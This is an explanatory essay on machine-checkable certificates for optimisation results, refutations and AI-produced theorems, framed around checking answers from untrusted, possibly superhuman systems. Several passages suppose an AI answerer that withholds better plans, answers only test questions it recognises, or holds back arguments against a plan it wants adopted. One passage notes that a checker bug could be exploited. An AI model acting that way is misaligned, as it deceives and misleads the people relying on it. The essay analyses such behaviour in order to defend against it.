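VeriPB is another certificate format, used for problems made up of yes-or-no decisions. The solver records its inference steps as it runs, which is known as proof logging. A VeriPB proof can certify upper and lower bounds on the minimum objective value, using a feasible solution for the upper bound and a chain of derived constraints for the lower.

*Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues, 2025) applies VeriPB to a method that alternates between two solvers. One solver collects requirements that every valid plan must meet. The other finds the lowest objective value possible under the requirements collected so far. This value is a lower bound for the full problem, which can only add requirements. If a valid plan achieves the same value, it is optimal.

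Proof logging exposed wrong answers from two solvers used for the second task. Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, wrongly claimed optimality nine times on four of the test problems. SCIP's exact mode gave four wrong results. Exact arithmetic prevents rounding errors, but a large program can still contain ordinary bugs, and the certificate helps catch both.

Ihalainen and colleagues kept much of Gurobi's speed by using it for most of the search. They used a slower solver that writes proofs only when Gurobi reported that the bound had reached the objective value of the best plan. Their best version solved 746 of 1,786 problems within an hour, and 741 with proof logging on. Gurobi without certificates solved 951.

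*Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization* (Koops, Le Berre and colleagues) measured the overhead for two other solvers, one of them in two versions. The table compares its results with those of Ihalainen and colleagues.

| Solver | Median extra time to write the proof | Median checking time compared with solving time | Hardest proofs to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
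| Sat4j, cutting planes | 2.6% | 0.54 times | 3.83 times solving time |
| Sat4j, resolution | 9.7% | 1.33 times | 3 unfinished after 10 hours |
| RoundingSat | 2.7% | 1.43 times | 9 ran out of memory and 1 out of disk space |
| Hitting-set method | 10.7% | 5.88 times | 29 of 741 not checked within 10 hours |

Logging overhead can be far above the median. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) reports a median overhead of 19% for another solver, but logging made it more than 4.61 times slower on a tenth of the problems. One RoundingSat proof filled all 100 gigabytes of available disk space.

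Checking can take longer than solving because the checker has to confirm everything the solver wrote down. For an ordinary solver, the certificate therefore adds work. A superhuman answerer doesn't have to submit a log of its search, so it might find a much shorter proof that the checker would accept just as readily.

Koops and colleagues pass each proof to CakePB, a second checker that, like the Lean checker con-leche, has been formally proved correct. CakePB outputs only a verdict, but *PBLean* (2026) describes how to bring the same proofs into Lean, where mathematicians can use the result as a step in proving a larger theorem.

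### Models that AI agents rewrite

The way an optimization problem is written can greatly affect how hard it is to solve. AI agents now rewrite problems to make them easier, but a rewritten problem can be easier because the agent accidentally dropped a constraint. *RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that catches such mistakes without solving either the original or the rewritten problem.

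In their example, goods have to pass through two links in a row. The first link costs 1 to open and the second costs 2. An agent replaces these two decisions with a single decision to open both for 3. The new version excludes plans that open only one link, which waste money because nothing can get through. RPX therefore allows the two versions to have different plans, but a certificate must show how to turn any valid plan for either version into a valid plan for the other that is at least as good. This ensures that the best plans in both versions are equally good.

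Bai and colleagues certified rewritten versions of all 240 problems in a standard collection. The median check took 0.312 seconds and the longest 57.8 seconds, although the largest certificate was 1.06 gigabytes. In one case, an agent had reduced the number of nonzero coefficients from 27.3 million to 138,331. The checker, RPX, rejected all 12,544 certificates that they had deliberately made invalid. They have not formally proved the checker correct, and they have not yet tested whether an agent can both rewrite a problem and certify the result by itself.

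*FLARE* (2026) instead uses Lean to prove that a way of rewriting is valid for a whole family of problems. Writing a proof can take 5 to 10 minutes. As with any Lean proof, someone still has to confirm that the formal statements are the intended ones.

An untrusted system could rewrite the problem, solve the new version, and give the asker a certificate for the rewrite and a dual bound for the solution. Together, these would prove a result about the original problem.

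### The value of the plan and of its certificate

Some optimization problems involve very large sums. MISO, which runs the electricity grid in much of the central United States, uses optimization to decide which power plants run and how much each produces. It estimated that its region saved $2.1 billion to $3.0 billion from 2007 through 2010. In 2016 and 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission bought airwaves from television stations and resold them to phone companies and other buyers. The auction raised $19.8 billion, of which the stations received about $10 billion. It depended on software that repeatedly checked whether the stations staying on air could share the remaining channels without interference.

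Hardly any of this value depended on certificates of optimality. If a new plan for a power grid costs $50 million less than the old one, the operator can confirm the saving by checking the constraints and adding up the costs. A dual bound only shows the most that a better plan could still save. If the new plan costs $1 billion, further search can save at most $20 million with a gap of 2%, or $100,000 with a gap of 0.01%, at which point the operator may reasonably stop. Hoen and Gleixner note that slightly suboptimal plans may be acceptable in the vast majority of industrial uses.

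A proof matters more when a small shortfall hurts a particular person. Koops and colleagues mention kidney allocation as one use of these solvers. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors don't match them swap donors. If the best arrangement allows 50 transplants, a plan that falls 2% short leaves one patient without a kidney. Hoen and Gleixner list chip verification and auctions for combinations of goods among the uses that need certainty. A losing bidder in such an auction has good reason to want proof that the auctioneer chose the best set of bids.

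A dual bound is also useful when people don't trust the answerer. Checking the plan protects them from a bad plan, but not from an answerer that withholds a much better one. The bound limits how much better a withheld plan could be.

Dual bounds also limit what a superhuman system could add. If a plan is already certified to within 0.01% of the best, no system can improve on it by more than that without changing the problem. The optimists' case is therefore stronger for problems that existing solvers can't handle. Many remain, and Bai and colleagues cite a project that used language models to help settle 52 of 217 open problems in the same library. Larger gains may come from problems that planners now simplify because the full version would take too long to solve.

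### Whether the model fits the world

A dual bound applies to the problem as written. The workshop's certificate proves that no plan earns more than 11 if the labour, material, demand and prices are as stated. If customers will buy only two batches of the first product instead of three, the certificate's arithmetic is still correct, but the "optimal" plan leaves one batch unsold and earns 8. Making 2 batches of the first product and 1⅓ of the second would have earned 8⅔.

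If the workshop learns the true demand before it starts, it can correct the limit and solve the problem again. The old multipliers immediately give a new bound, 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, but it isn't tight. A missing constraint is harder to notice. A kidney exchange might leave out a medical reason why two people can't be matched, and the solver would treat the match as valid.

A more powerful solver can make such omissions more harmful, because it searches for the best-scoring plan and is likely to find plans that look good only because the model is wrong. SCIP's false cost of 11,209 arose in a similar way, from a plan that existed only because the solver allowed small violations of the constraints. Exact arithmetic prevents those violations, but it doesn't correct for constraints missing from the model.

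Bai and colleagues likewise point out that translating a verbal description into a numerical model needs separate validation. People can test a model against past records or try a plan on a small scale before they depend on it. If the untrusted system also writes the model, people have to check every cost and constraint themselves.

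## Claims that no solution exists

A dual bound supports one kind of negative claim, that no plan does better than a stated limit. Other negative claims include that no smaller circuit does the same job and that no attacker can reach a certain computer. Presenting a solution can prove that one exists, but proving that none exists requires ruling out every candidate.

A proof that no solution exists can be far longer than a solution, even when the two questions are nearly identical. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of two of them add up to the square of the third, as in 3² + 4² = 5². In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) asked whether the numbers from 1 to n can be split into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple. Such a split exists for n = 7,824, and a computer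 can check it in a second. For n = 7,825 there is none, and their proof of this took up almost 200 terabytes.

### Why some best answers may have no short proof

If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, some true claims that no solution exists have no short proof. The same holds for some true claims that a plan is the best. One example is the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a logical formula as possible, where each clause lists alternatives and requires at least one of them to hold. If NP and coNP differ, some formulas have no short certificate of their best possible score.

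1. If a formula with 100 clauses is unsatisfiable, its best score is at most 99. The certificate for that score shows that no assignment satisfies all 100, so it is a short refutation.
2. Since every question in NP translates into satisfiability, a short refutation of the resulting formula certifies a no.
3. Every question in coNP is a question in NP with yes and no swapped. Its yes answers would then have short certificates, so coNP would lie within NP. The same swap puts NP within coNP, and the two classes would be equal.

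The argument also applies to route planning and any other optimization problem that can express satisfiability. It does not apply to linear programs, because Farkas's lemma gives every infeasible one a short refutation. The conjecture implies only that some hard cases exist, and those cases may be rare in practice.

Nobody has proved that NP and coNP differ. A proof would also show that P and NP differ, because a fast method for answering a yes-or-no question can confirm either answer. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is 96% confident that P and NP differ. He had lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026.

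The exponential time hypothesis, from 1999, held that any algorithm for deciding whether formulas with three alternatives per clause are satisfiable needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, for some fixed c above 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent that grows only like n log log n / √log n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another fast algorithm, which uses no randomness. When it finds a formula unsatisfiable, a record of its run and the proof that the algorithm is correct together form a refutation of that formula. Very large formulas therefore have shorter refutations than the hypothesis suggested, though still far longer than polynomial. At practical sizes there may be no saving. For a million variables, with logarithms to base 2, OpenAI's expression is still about 0.97n,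 before multiplying by a constant that may be larger than 1.

### Refuting a formula clause by clause

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small unsatisfiable formula with four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Suppose x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which violates clause 2. So x must be true, which becomes clause 5. But if x is true, clause 3 forces y to be true, which violates clause 4, so no assignment satisfies all the clauses. The whole certificate is two lines: "x, from 1 and 2" and "contradiction, from 5, 3 and 4".

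Trying all four assignments would have been just as quick. Larger formulas have far too many assignments to try, but a derived clause like "x" excludes half of them at once.

Solvers derive such clauses as they search and can log them as a refutation. DRAT (deletion resolution asymmetric tautology) is a widely used format for these logs. Each line of a DRAT proof adds or deletes a clause, and the last line adds a contradiction. To test a new clause, the checker assumes that it is false and follows the forced values until some clause is violated. Deleting clauses that the proof no longer needs speeds up the check.

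DRAT also allows a clause that doesn't follow from the others, as long as adding it can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. For example, "x or y" doesn't imply x, because y alone could be true. But if no clause contains "not x", making x true can't make any clause false, so the proof may add x. If some clauses do contain "not x", the checker must confirm that each of them would still be true after the change. Rules like this let a proof use symmetry. In the Pythagorean problem the two groups are interchangeable, so Heule and colleagues could put the number 2,520 in the first group and ignore every split that puts it in the second.

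A DRAT checker has to search for the clauses that force each value. In the newer LRAT format, the proof lists those clauses, as in "from 1 and 2" above, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking an LRAT proof can now take less time than solving the problem.

### Checkers that accepted false refutations

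Philipp had AI agents write new checkers, along with formal proofs that the checkers are sound, and compared them with existing ones. The comparison exposed a bug in drat-trim, a popular DRAT checker. Drat-trim reads a number with a leading zero as base 8, so it treats variable 010 as variable 8. It therefore accepted a refutation of a satisfiable formula that requires variable 8 to be true and variable 010 to be false. An untrusted answerer could exploit this bug only if it also wrote the formula.

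The LRAT checker distributed with drat-trim has a more dangerous flaw. It can accept a claim of contradiction with no supporting clauses. For example, it accepted a refutation of "(x or y) and (not x or y)", which is satisfied whenever y is true. Philipp's checkers rejected both false refutations.

A sound checker can also approve a valid refutation of the wrong problem. Sundance, a solver for verifying programs, ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, so it could report a contradiction between assumptions that never applied at the same time. To catch this, the checker has to read the original problem rather than the solver's version of it.

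### Making the Pythagorean proof smaller and safer

The formula for the Pythagorean problem has one variable per number, and the variable is true if the number goes in the first group. Each triple adds two clauses, one requiring a member in the first group and one requiring a member in the second. A 19-line program generates the formula. Heule and colleagues divided the problem into a million cases and solved them in about two days on 800 processor cores.

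Part of the reason why 7,825 fails fits on one line:

5180² + 5865² = 625² + 7800² = 7825².

In every valid split of the numbers up to 7,824, one group contains 5,180 and 5,865 and the other contains 625 and 7,800. Adding 7,825 to either group completes a triple. But proving that every valid split has this property again requires excluding all the exceptions. Heule and colleagues left open whether a human-readable proof exists.

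The published file contains only the proof's division into cases, which reduces the download to 68 gigabytes. Anyone can use it to regenerate the full proof in about 13,000 hours of processor time and check that proof in another 16,000.

Later work reduced how much people had to take on trust. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes running a formally verified checker on all million cases, which took 2,608 days of processor time. Adding hints increased the proof from 175 to 389 terabytes, but the checker never used more than 67 megabytes of memory. The result still depended on the formula correctly encoding the problem. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) notes that researchers have also formally verified the proof as a whole, including the method of dividing it into cases.

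*Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) presents a tool that reads a refutation piece by piece while turning it into a Lean theorem. Mathematicians can then prove in Lean that the refuted formula matches their original question. On a 276-megabyte certificate, the tool needed about 15 times as much processor time as the fastest verified checker in the comparison.

Many refutations take far less computation. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) proves that no five rankings produce certain patterns of majority wins. Solving and checking together took 25 to about 1,300 hours per certified result. Still, researchers don't certify every negative claim. *Lower Bounds for the Hales-Jewett Numbers via Symmetric and One-Weight Colorings* (2026) reports a brute-force check of every colouring that its solvers found, but it reports checking only one refutation, which took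 166 seconds. Its other negative claims depend on the solvers being correct.

### Circuits that might or might not be the smallest

*The Refutation Gap* measures the size and checking time of certificates for such claims about circuits made of XOR gates, which output 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is 1. It covers 121 results of the form "the smallest circuit has m gates". A checker confirmed refutations for 111, each showing that m − 1 gates are too few. Simple counting settled the other 10. The median refutation was 1.1 megabytes, and checking typically took 1.9 times as long as solving. The largest was 301 megabytes and took 440 seconds to check.

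All 121 circuits have at most nine inputs. The solver couldn't solve even the easiest of the decisive questions for circuits with 11 inputs. The checker was also drat-trim, and there is only an informal argument that each formula represents the circuit problem correctly.

Circuits that people use are larger. MixColumns, a step in the AES cipher, has 32 inputs and 32 outputs. Since 2001, researchers have published nine gate counts for it, and the best has fallen from 108 to 88, most recently with help from OpenAI models. Anyone can test a circuit by running it, but none of these publications gives a lower bound. The only known bound is 32 gates, because each of the 32 outputs is a different combination of several inputs and needs its own gate. The minimum could be anywhere from 32 to 88, so a designer can't tell whether looking for an 87-gate circuit is worthwhile. A superhuman system could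 settle this by proving that no 87-gate circuit exists, if there is a short enough proof.

Even when nobody can certify the final answer, smaller negative claims can speed up the search for it. *CASP* (Li and Hai, 2026) uses an untrusted machine-learning model to suggest which parts of a search a solver can skip, and a checker tests each suggestion before the solver acts on it. When the problems differed from those in training, acting on unchecked suggestions lost up to 26% of the best possible value, but checking them first prevented any loss.

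### Negative claims about the world

"No cheaper treatment exists" might mean that none of the 40 approved drugs for a disease costs less and did as well in trials. A checker with the prices and trial results can verify this by going through the list. The claim might instead cover every molecule that chemists could make. Even if a size limit makes the number of molecules finite, nobody can write down a formula for which ones would work in a patient, so there is no formula from which to prove that a cheaper treatment doesn't exist.

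Security analysts face a similar choice when they claim that no attack path exists. They can list the machines in a network, the connections between them, the known flaws and the moves open to an attacker. A refutation then excludes every sequence of those moves, including ones nobody had thought of, though often only up to a certain length. It doesn't exclude an attacker who knows of an unlisted flaw or bribes an employee. The claim that nobody can break the network's security covers those attackers too, but no one can list everything they might do.

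Some practical questions reduce entirely to mathematics. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) concerns rules that combine several people's rankings into one. It shows that under any rule meeting certain basic conditions, someone can have a reason to misreport their ranking. A solver proved the result for small cases, a further argument extended it to larger ones, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked both parts. A committee that needs all the conditions can therefore stop looking for a rule that meets them and never rewards misreporting. The certificate gives little insight into why no such rule exists, since the readable proof of one small case runs to more than 20 pages.

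A certificate can even exclude infinitely many candidates. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that circuits of addition and multiplication with polynomially many gates can't compute the permanent, a number derived from a square table of numbers. Aaronson notes that both proofs come with Lean code. The proofs cover every such circuit because these circuits have an exact mathematical definition.

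When complexity theorists and cryptographers can't prove that a problem is hard, they often rely on other people's failed attempts to solve it. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from two years earlier that cites such failures as one reason to believe certain problems have no fast algorithm, while acknowledging that they are not mathematical evidence. These failures can be misleading. In the case of the exponential time hypothesis, researchers failed for 27 years to find a faster algorithm before AI systems found one.

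### What an answerer's silence proves

If Aaronson's honest genie stays silent, there is no evidence to find. Davis suggested asking the genie for the smallest counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis or the Collatz conjecture. If the genie couldn't name one within its limit of 1,000 characters, any counterexample would be larger than about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Aaronson replied that a counterexample to Collatz might take far too long to verify. The genie's silence wouldn't rule out such a counterexample.

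This inference assumes that the genie is both able and willing to answer. Let p be the probability, before anyone asks, that the object exists. Let r be the probability that the answerer would produce it if it does. After silence, the probability that the object exists is

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

If a solution has a 50% chance of existing and the answerer would provide an existing solution 90% of the time, receiving none lowers the chance that one exists to about 9%. If the answerer would provide it only 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 47%. If the answerer would never provide it, the chance stays at 50%.

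Failure to certify a result can look like evidence that no certificate exists. A draft of *The Refutation Gap* reported that four results had resisted certification, but the attempts had only run into a time limit. All four results passed once the author removed it.

Willingness is harder to measure. An asker can mix in questions with known answers and see how many the system gets right, but a hostile system that recognizes the test questions could answer only those. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a commenter on Aaronson's post, worried that people would accept plans that merely sound good. One possible safeguard was to ask the genie whether any argument would convince them that a given plan was bad. A willing genie's silence would be reassuring, but a genie that wanted people to adopt the plan would withhold the argument. Stephens-Davidowitz suspected that even with such safeguards, an adversarial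 oracle would be far more likely to lead to dystopia than utopia.

To avoid relying on the system's willingness, the asker can request either the object or a refutation, or an interactive proof where a refutation would be too long. If the system supplies none of these, the asker should treat the question as open. Philipp likewise attaches no claim to the verdict "not certified".

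## Mathematical theorems with practical consequences

A refutation such as the one for the Pythagorean problem settles one finite question, whereas a theorem can cover infinitely many cases, including ones nobody has met yet. A certified proof might therefore be worth much more than a certified schedule. But however powerful the prover, someone must first state the theorem without knowing whether it is true, and the theorem matters in practice only if knowing whether it holds would change what somebody does.

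The questions that meet these conditions are mostly about exactly defined things, such as algorithms, codes and numbers. A theorem can guarantee an algorithm's performance. It can show that breaking a security system is at least as hard as solving a well-studied problem, or that something people are looking for doesn't exist. It can also remove an assumption that earlier results depended on.

### Algorithms with a proven guarantee

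Engineers often need the lowest point of a surface with many dimensions, for example when they fit a model to data. Gradient descent starts anywhere and repeatedly steps downhill. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov devised a faster version, in which each step also depends on the path so far. Suppose the surface is convex (shaped like a bowl), the starting point is a distance R from the lowest point, and the slope changes by at most L per unit of distance. After k steps, the remaining height above the minimum is at most

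- LR²/(2k) for gradient descent
- 2LR²/(k + 1)² for Nesterov's method

With L = 1 and R = 10, the engineer knows before running either method that gradient descent will get within 0.005 of the minimum in at most 10,000 steps, and Nesterov's method in at most 199.

These bounds limit the height but not the position, so they don't rule out the method moving forever across the bottom of a bowl if it is flat. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician then at UCLA, proved in 2025 that the method always settles on one point. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how he found the proof with ChatGPT, which kept giving him wrong proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu checked each attempt, kept the correct parts and fed them back. A simplified case took about 12 hours over three days, and the full result took a few more days.

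Engineers had been using the method for the 42 years that the question was open. The guarantee also requires a convex surface, and the loss surfaces of neural networks are not convex.

Some mathematical guarantees are too weak to matter in practice. From the 1960s until October 2026, computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, took about N log N steps for N measurements. OpenAI then proved that about N(log N)^0.9999999999999 steps are enough. For a million measurements, this formula saves about three steps in every ten trillion. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, doesn't expect anyone to use the method soon. In November OpenAI lowered the exponent to about ½, which could cut the number of steps for a million measurements to about a quarter if the factors that the formula leaves out are small.

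### Security reductions

A security reduction is a proof that anyone who could break a system could also solve some well-studied problem. In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption system in which reading a message means finding a square root modulo N, where N is the product of two secret primes. He proved that anyone who can find such roots can also factor N. With N = 391, the argument runs as follows:

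1. Pick a number at random, say 100, and square it. Dividing 10,000 by 391 leaves a remainder of 225.
2. Give 225 to the supposed codebreaker and ask for a number whose square leaves that remainder. There are four below 391: 15, 100, 291 and 376.
3. Suppose the reply is 15. Since 100² and 15² leave the same remainder, 391 divides their difference, which is (100 − 15)(100 + 15) = 85 × 115.
4. 391 divides neither 85 nor 115, so it must share a factor with each. Euclid's method finds 17 from the first and 23 from the second.

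A reply of 376 also works, but replies of 100 and 291 reveal nothing. The codebreaker can't tell which root the asker started from, so each attempt has a 50% chance of success.

The theorem means that users of the system need not worry about attacks that avoid factoring, but it covers only eavesdroppers. If the owner of a key decrypts whatever strangers send and shows them the results, a stranger can send 225 and learn the factors in the same way. If someone found a fast way to factor, the theorem would still be true but would have no practical value.

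### Impossibility results

Programs for graphics, physics and AI spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The school method for multiplying two 2 × 2 tables uses eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven. His method also works on larger tables, by treating each as a 2 × 2 table of smaller ones, so doubling the number of rows and columns multiplies the work by seven instead of eight. Researchers spent decades reducing this factor. It can't go below four, because doubling the rows and columns gives four times as many entries, but many researchers were extremely confident that it could get arbitrarily close to four.

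According to Aaronson (2026) in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, OpenAI proved in November that the best possible method has an exponent of exactly 9/4. Doubling the number of rows and columns therefore multiplies the work by about 4.76, and there is no point looking for a method with a factor of 4.5. The theorem describes only how the work grows as table size increases without limit, so someone could still find a faster program for tables with 1,000 rows, the size at which an engineer might want one.

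An impossibility theorem can also be a reason to change the question. The Max Cut problem asks how to divide a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An algorithm from 1995 always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number. OpenAI's October results include a proof that guaranteeing more than this for every network is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it if P and NP differ. A planner should therefore look for a good division of one particular network, with a dual bound to show how good it is, rather than a better general method.

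### Removing an assumption

RSA keys need large primes, so software must test whether a number is prime. If 391 were prime, 2³⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 391. Since 2³⁹⁰ is the square of 2¹⁹⁵, and the only square roots of 1 modulo a prime are 1 and −1, 2¹⁹⁵ would leave a remainder of 1 or 390 (which is −1 modulo 391). It leaves 348, so 391 is not prime. This proof does not reveal the factors of 391.

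Some numbers that aren't prime pass this test for some bases (2 was the base here). In 1976 Gary Miller proved that a limited set of bases exposes all such numbers if the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a broader version of the Riemann hypothesis, is true. Eric Bach later showed that trying every base up to 2(ln n)² is enough, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is about 950,000 bases for a 300-digit number. Until November 2026, passing the test for all of them proved that a number was prime only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis was true. Alpöge's proof includes the version that Miller and Bach needed, so the result no longer depends on an unproven hypothesis.

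In practice this changes very little. Software usually tests a number against a few dozen random bases, and a number that isn't prime passes 40 of them less than once in 10²⁴ attempts. A polynomial-time test that gives complete certainty without relying on any unproven hypothesis has also existed since 2002.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test of the sceptics

Bob, in Yudkowsky's dialogue, dismissed the Riemann hypothesis as useless for saving the world. The hypothesis limits how much the number of primes up to n can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes up to one million, and the estimate is off by 130. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* (2026) puts the largest error the hypothesis allows there at about 550. Anyone can count the primes up to a million directly, but nobody can count the primes up to a 300-digit number that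 way.

Alpöge recalls steering the work towards a promising combination of two ideas, after which Claude, Anthropic's AI system, "far outpaced me near the finish line". The 17 million lines of Lean had no accompanying paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

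The Lean and Mathlib communities report that dozens of people compiled the original version and obtained the same file of raw proof steps. The checkers then read only that file, so hidden code in the original could not have interfered with them. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes separate checks at the University of Waterloo, which both versions passed. Six checkers accepted the short version in five hours.

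On the day Alpöge released the proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another proof of the same hypothesis, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo in ordinary mathematical prose. Within hours, readers using AI had reported problems in it. Experts usually take months to assess famous claims of this kind. The proof Alpöge released was longer and far less readable than Masullo's, but it was settled within a day because machines could check it.

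Understanding it will take much longer. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of several AI systems, and it still depends on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

So far, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has mainly benefited mathematicians. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that they had already proved hundreds of results of the form "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", all of which now hold without the "if". Yates expects no new technology from the proof itself, but compares it to learning the structure of the atom before anyone had thought of nuclear power. The gain may be smaller than it seems even within number theory, because an earlier AI proof had shown that the hypothesis is at least approximately true. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks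 that earlier result already had most of the same implications.

Many people asked whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis endangers encryption. In *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (Key Material, 2026), the cryptographer Sophie Schmieg answers that it means "nothing at all" for cryptography. She distinguishes three branches of number theory (analytic, algebraic and arithmetic) and stresses that they do not connect. The hypothesis belongs to the analytic branch, which studies how common primes are.

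RSA software makes a key by picking random numbers until it finds a prime, and the prime number theorem, proved in 1896, predicts how many tries this takes. About one in 690 numbers with 300 digits is prime. The Riemann hypothesis, if true, would guarantee that the standard estimate of this share is right to more than a hundred decimal places, but that makes no difference to how long the software runs.

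Knowing how many primes there are doesn't help an attacker find the two primes used to make a particular key. Attackers also never needed a proof, because a factoring method that relied on the hypothesis would have worked just as well before November 2026.

So far, Bob has been right about the Riemann hypothesis, even by the ordinary standard of usefulness. But it is a poor test of theorems in general, because nearly everyone already believed it and anyone could act on it without a proof. A proof should matter more when people are unsure of the answer or wrong about it, as many were about matrix multiplication.

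### A theorem that limits quantum computers

The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem bears more directly on what people should try to build. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured it in 2009, and in November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof that it had obtained with an unreleased version of Claude. The theorem concerns how many bits a computer has to read to answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits. On most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer with vastly fewer reads than an ordinary one.

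Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains how the conjecture leads to this limit:

1. If a quantum algorithm makes T reads, the probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T.
2. By the theorem, a polynomial of degree d whose values lie between 0 and 1 either barely varies or has a bit with substantial influence, meaning that flipping this bit changes the value noticeably on average. The proof puts the influence at roughly 1/d⁶ or more.
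3. An ordinary computer finds that bit, reads it, puts its value into the polynomial and looks for the next influential bit.
4. When none is left, the polynomial is nearly constant, so the computer knows how the quantum algorithm would probably have answered.

The number of reads this takes is only polynomial in T.

The proof has a Lean certificate, and experts have also read and understood it. People still misread the theorem. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told 137,000 followers that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the theorem has no effect on Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring, which works on highly regular data, or on simulations of physics and chemistry. Even with random data, quantum computers can be exponentially faster at some search problems.

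Someone choosing applications for a quantum computer can therefore rule out one kind and still consider those that attract most of the money. Few plans will change, because most researchers had never expected a speedup of the excluded kind.

### What a count of solved problems measures

AI has now produced enough theorems for people to count them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year saw more than four.

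The ranking is based on how often papers mention a problem, which measures how much mathematicians write about it. The Riemann hypothesis ranks high because so many papers assumed it. A question that matters only to the designers of one kind of engine might not appear in any mathematics paper, however valuable its answer would be.

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) had language models compare problems for importance, with practical impact as one of several criteria. Number theory and arithmetic geometry still account for 117 of the 500, compared with 8 for applied and computational mathematics. Another 26 fall under cryptography, coding, information and optimization.

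Three days after OpenAI released its 372 results in October, Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of any of them. He was sure some would follow once people understood the new ideas, and in November he predicted that some of the coming algorithms would break cryptosystems now in use. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 suggest he was right. Those weaknesses have already led organizations to replace their cryptography sooner, which none of the famous theorems has done.

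### Certifying what people already believed

A certificate can be useful even for a theorem that nobody doubts. In mathematics, a group is a collection of reversible moves that can be made one after another, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube. Finite simple groups are finite groups that can't be broken down into smaller groups, much as primes can't be factored into smaller numbers. The classification theorem sorts them all into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions.

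The proof of the classification of finite simple groups took about 15,000 pages by many authors. Mathematicians announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but one part had a serious gap, which took until 2004 and more than 1,000 further pages to fill. Meanwhile, others had been building on the theorem.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked version of the proof in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, had finished it in 24 days. They found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, but the theorem still holds. If experts were already 99% sure of the theorem, the certificate raised their confidence by only one percentage point, but that gain extends to every result that depends on the theorem, and few people were willing to reread 15,000 pages to get it. Users of the new version only have to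 confirm that it states the list of groups correctly.

Newer results need certificates more because people have had less time to find the mistakes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that 42% of OpenAI's 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14 others. According to Aaronson, several AI results without a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted as of November 20, but none with one had.

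### Is the statement the hard part?

Bob also complained that most of the work lies in thinking of the theorem. Bessis's experience, described in *The fall of the theorem economy*, supports this. One of his best theorems took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to state. He later used one of those definitions to prove a well-known conjecture, which made his reputation, though he considers the definitions the better work.

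Bessis also cites the mathematician Daniel Litt's assessment of First Proof, a challenge from February 2026 in which AI systems tried ten research questions. Litt thought the systems had together probably solved six to eight. But the people who had solved the same questions often invented new objects and terms that others could reuse, while the models "usually just plow ahead". In September, 25 Fields Medalists made a related complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding.

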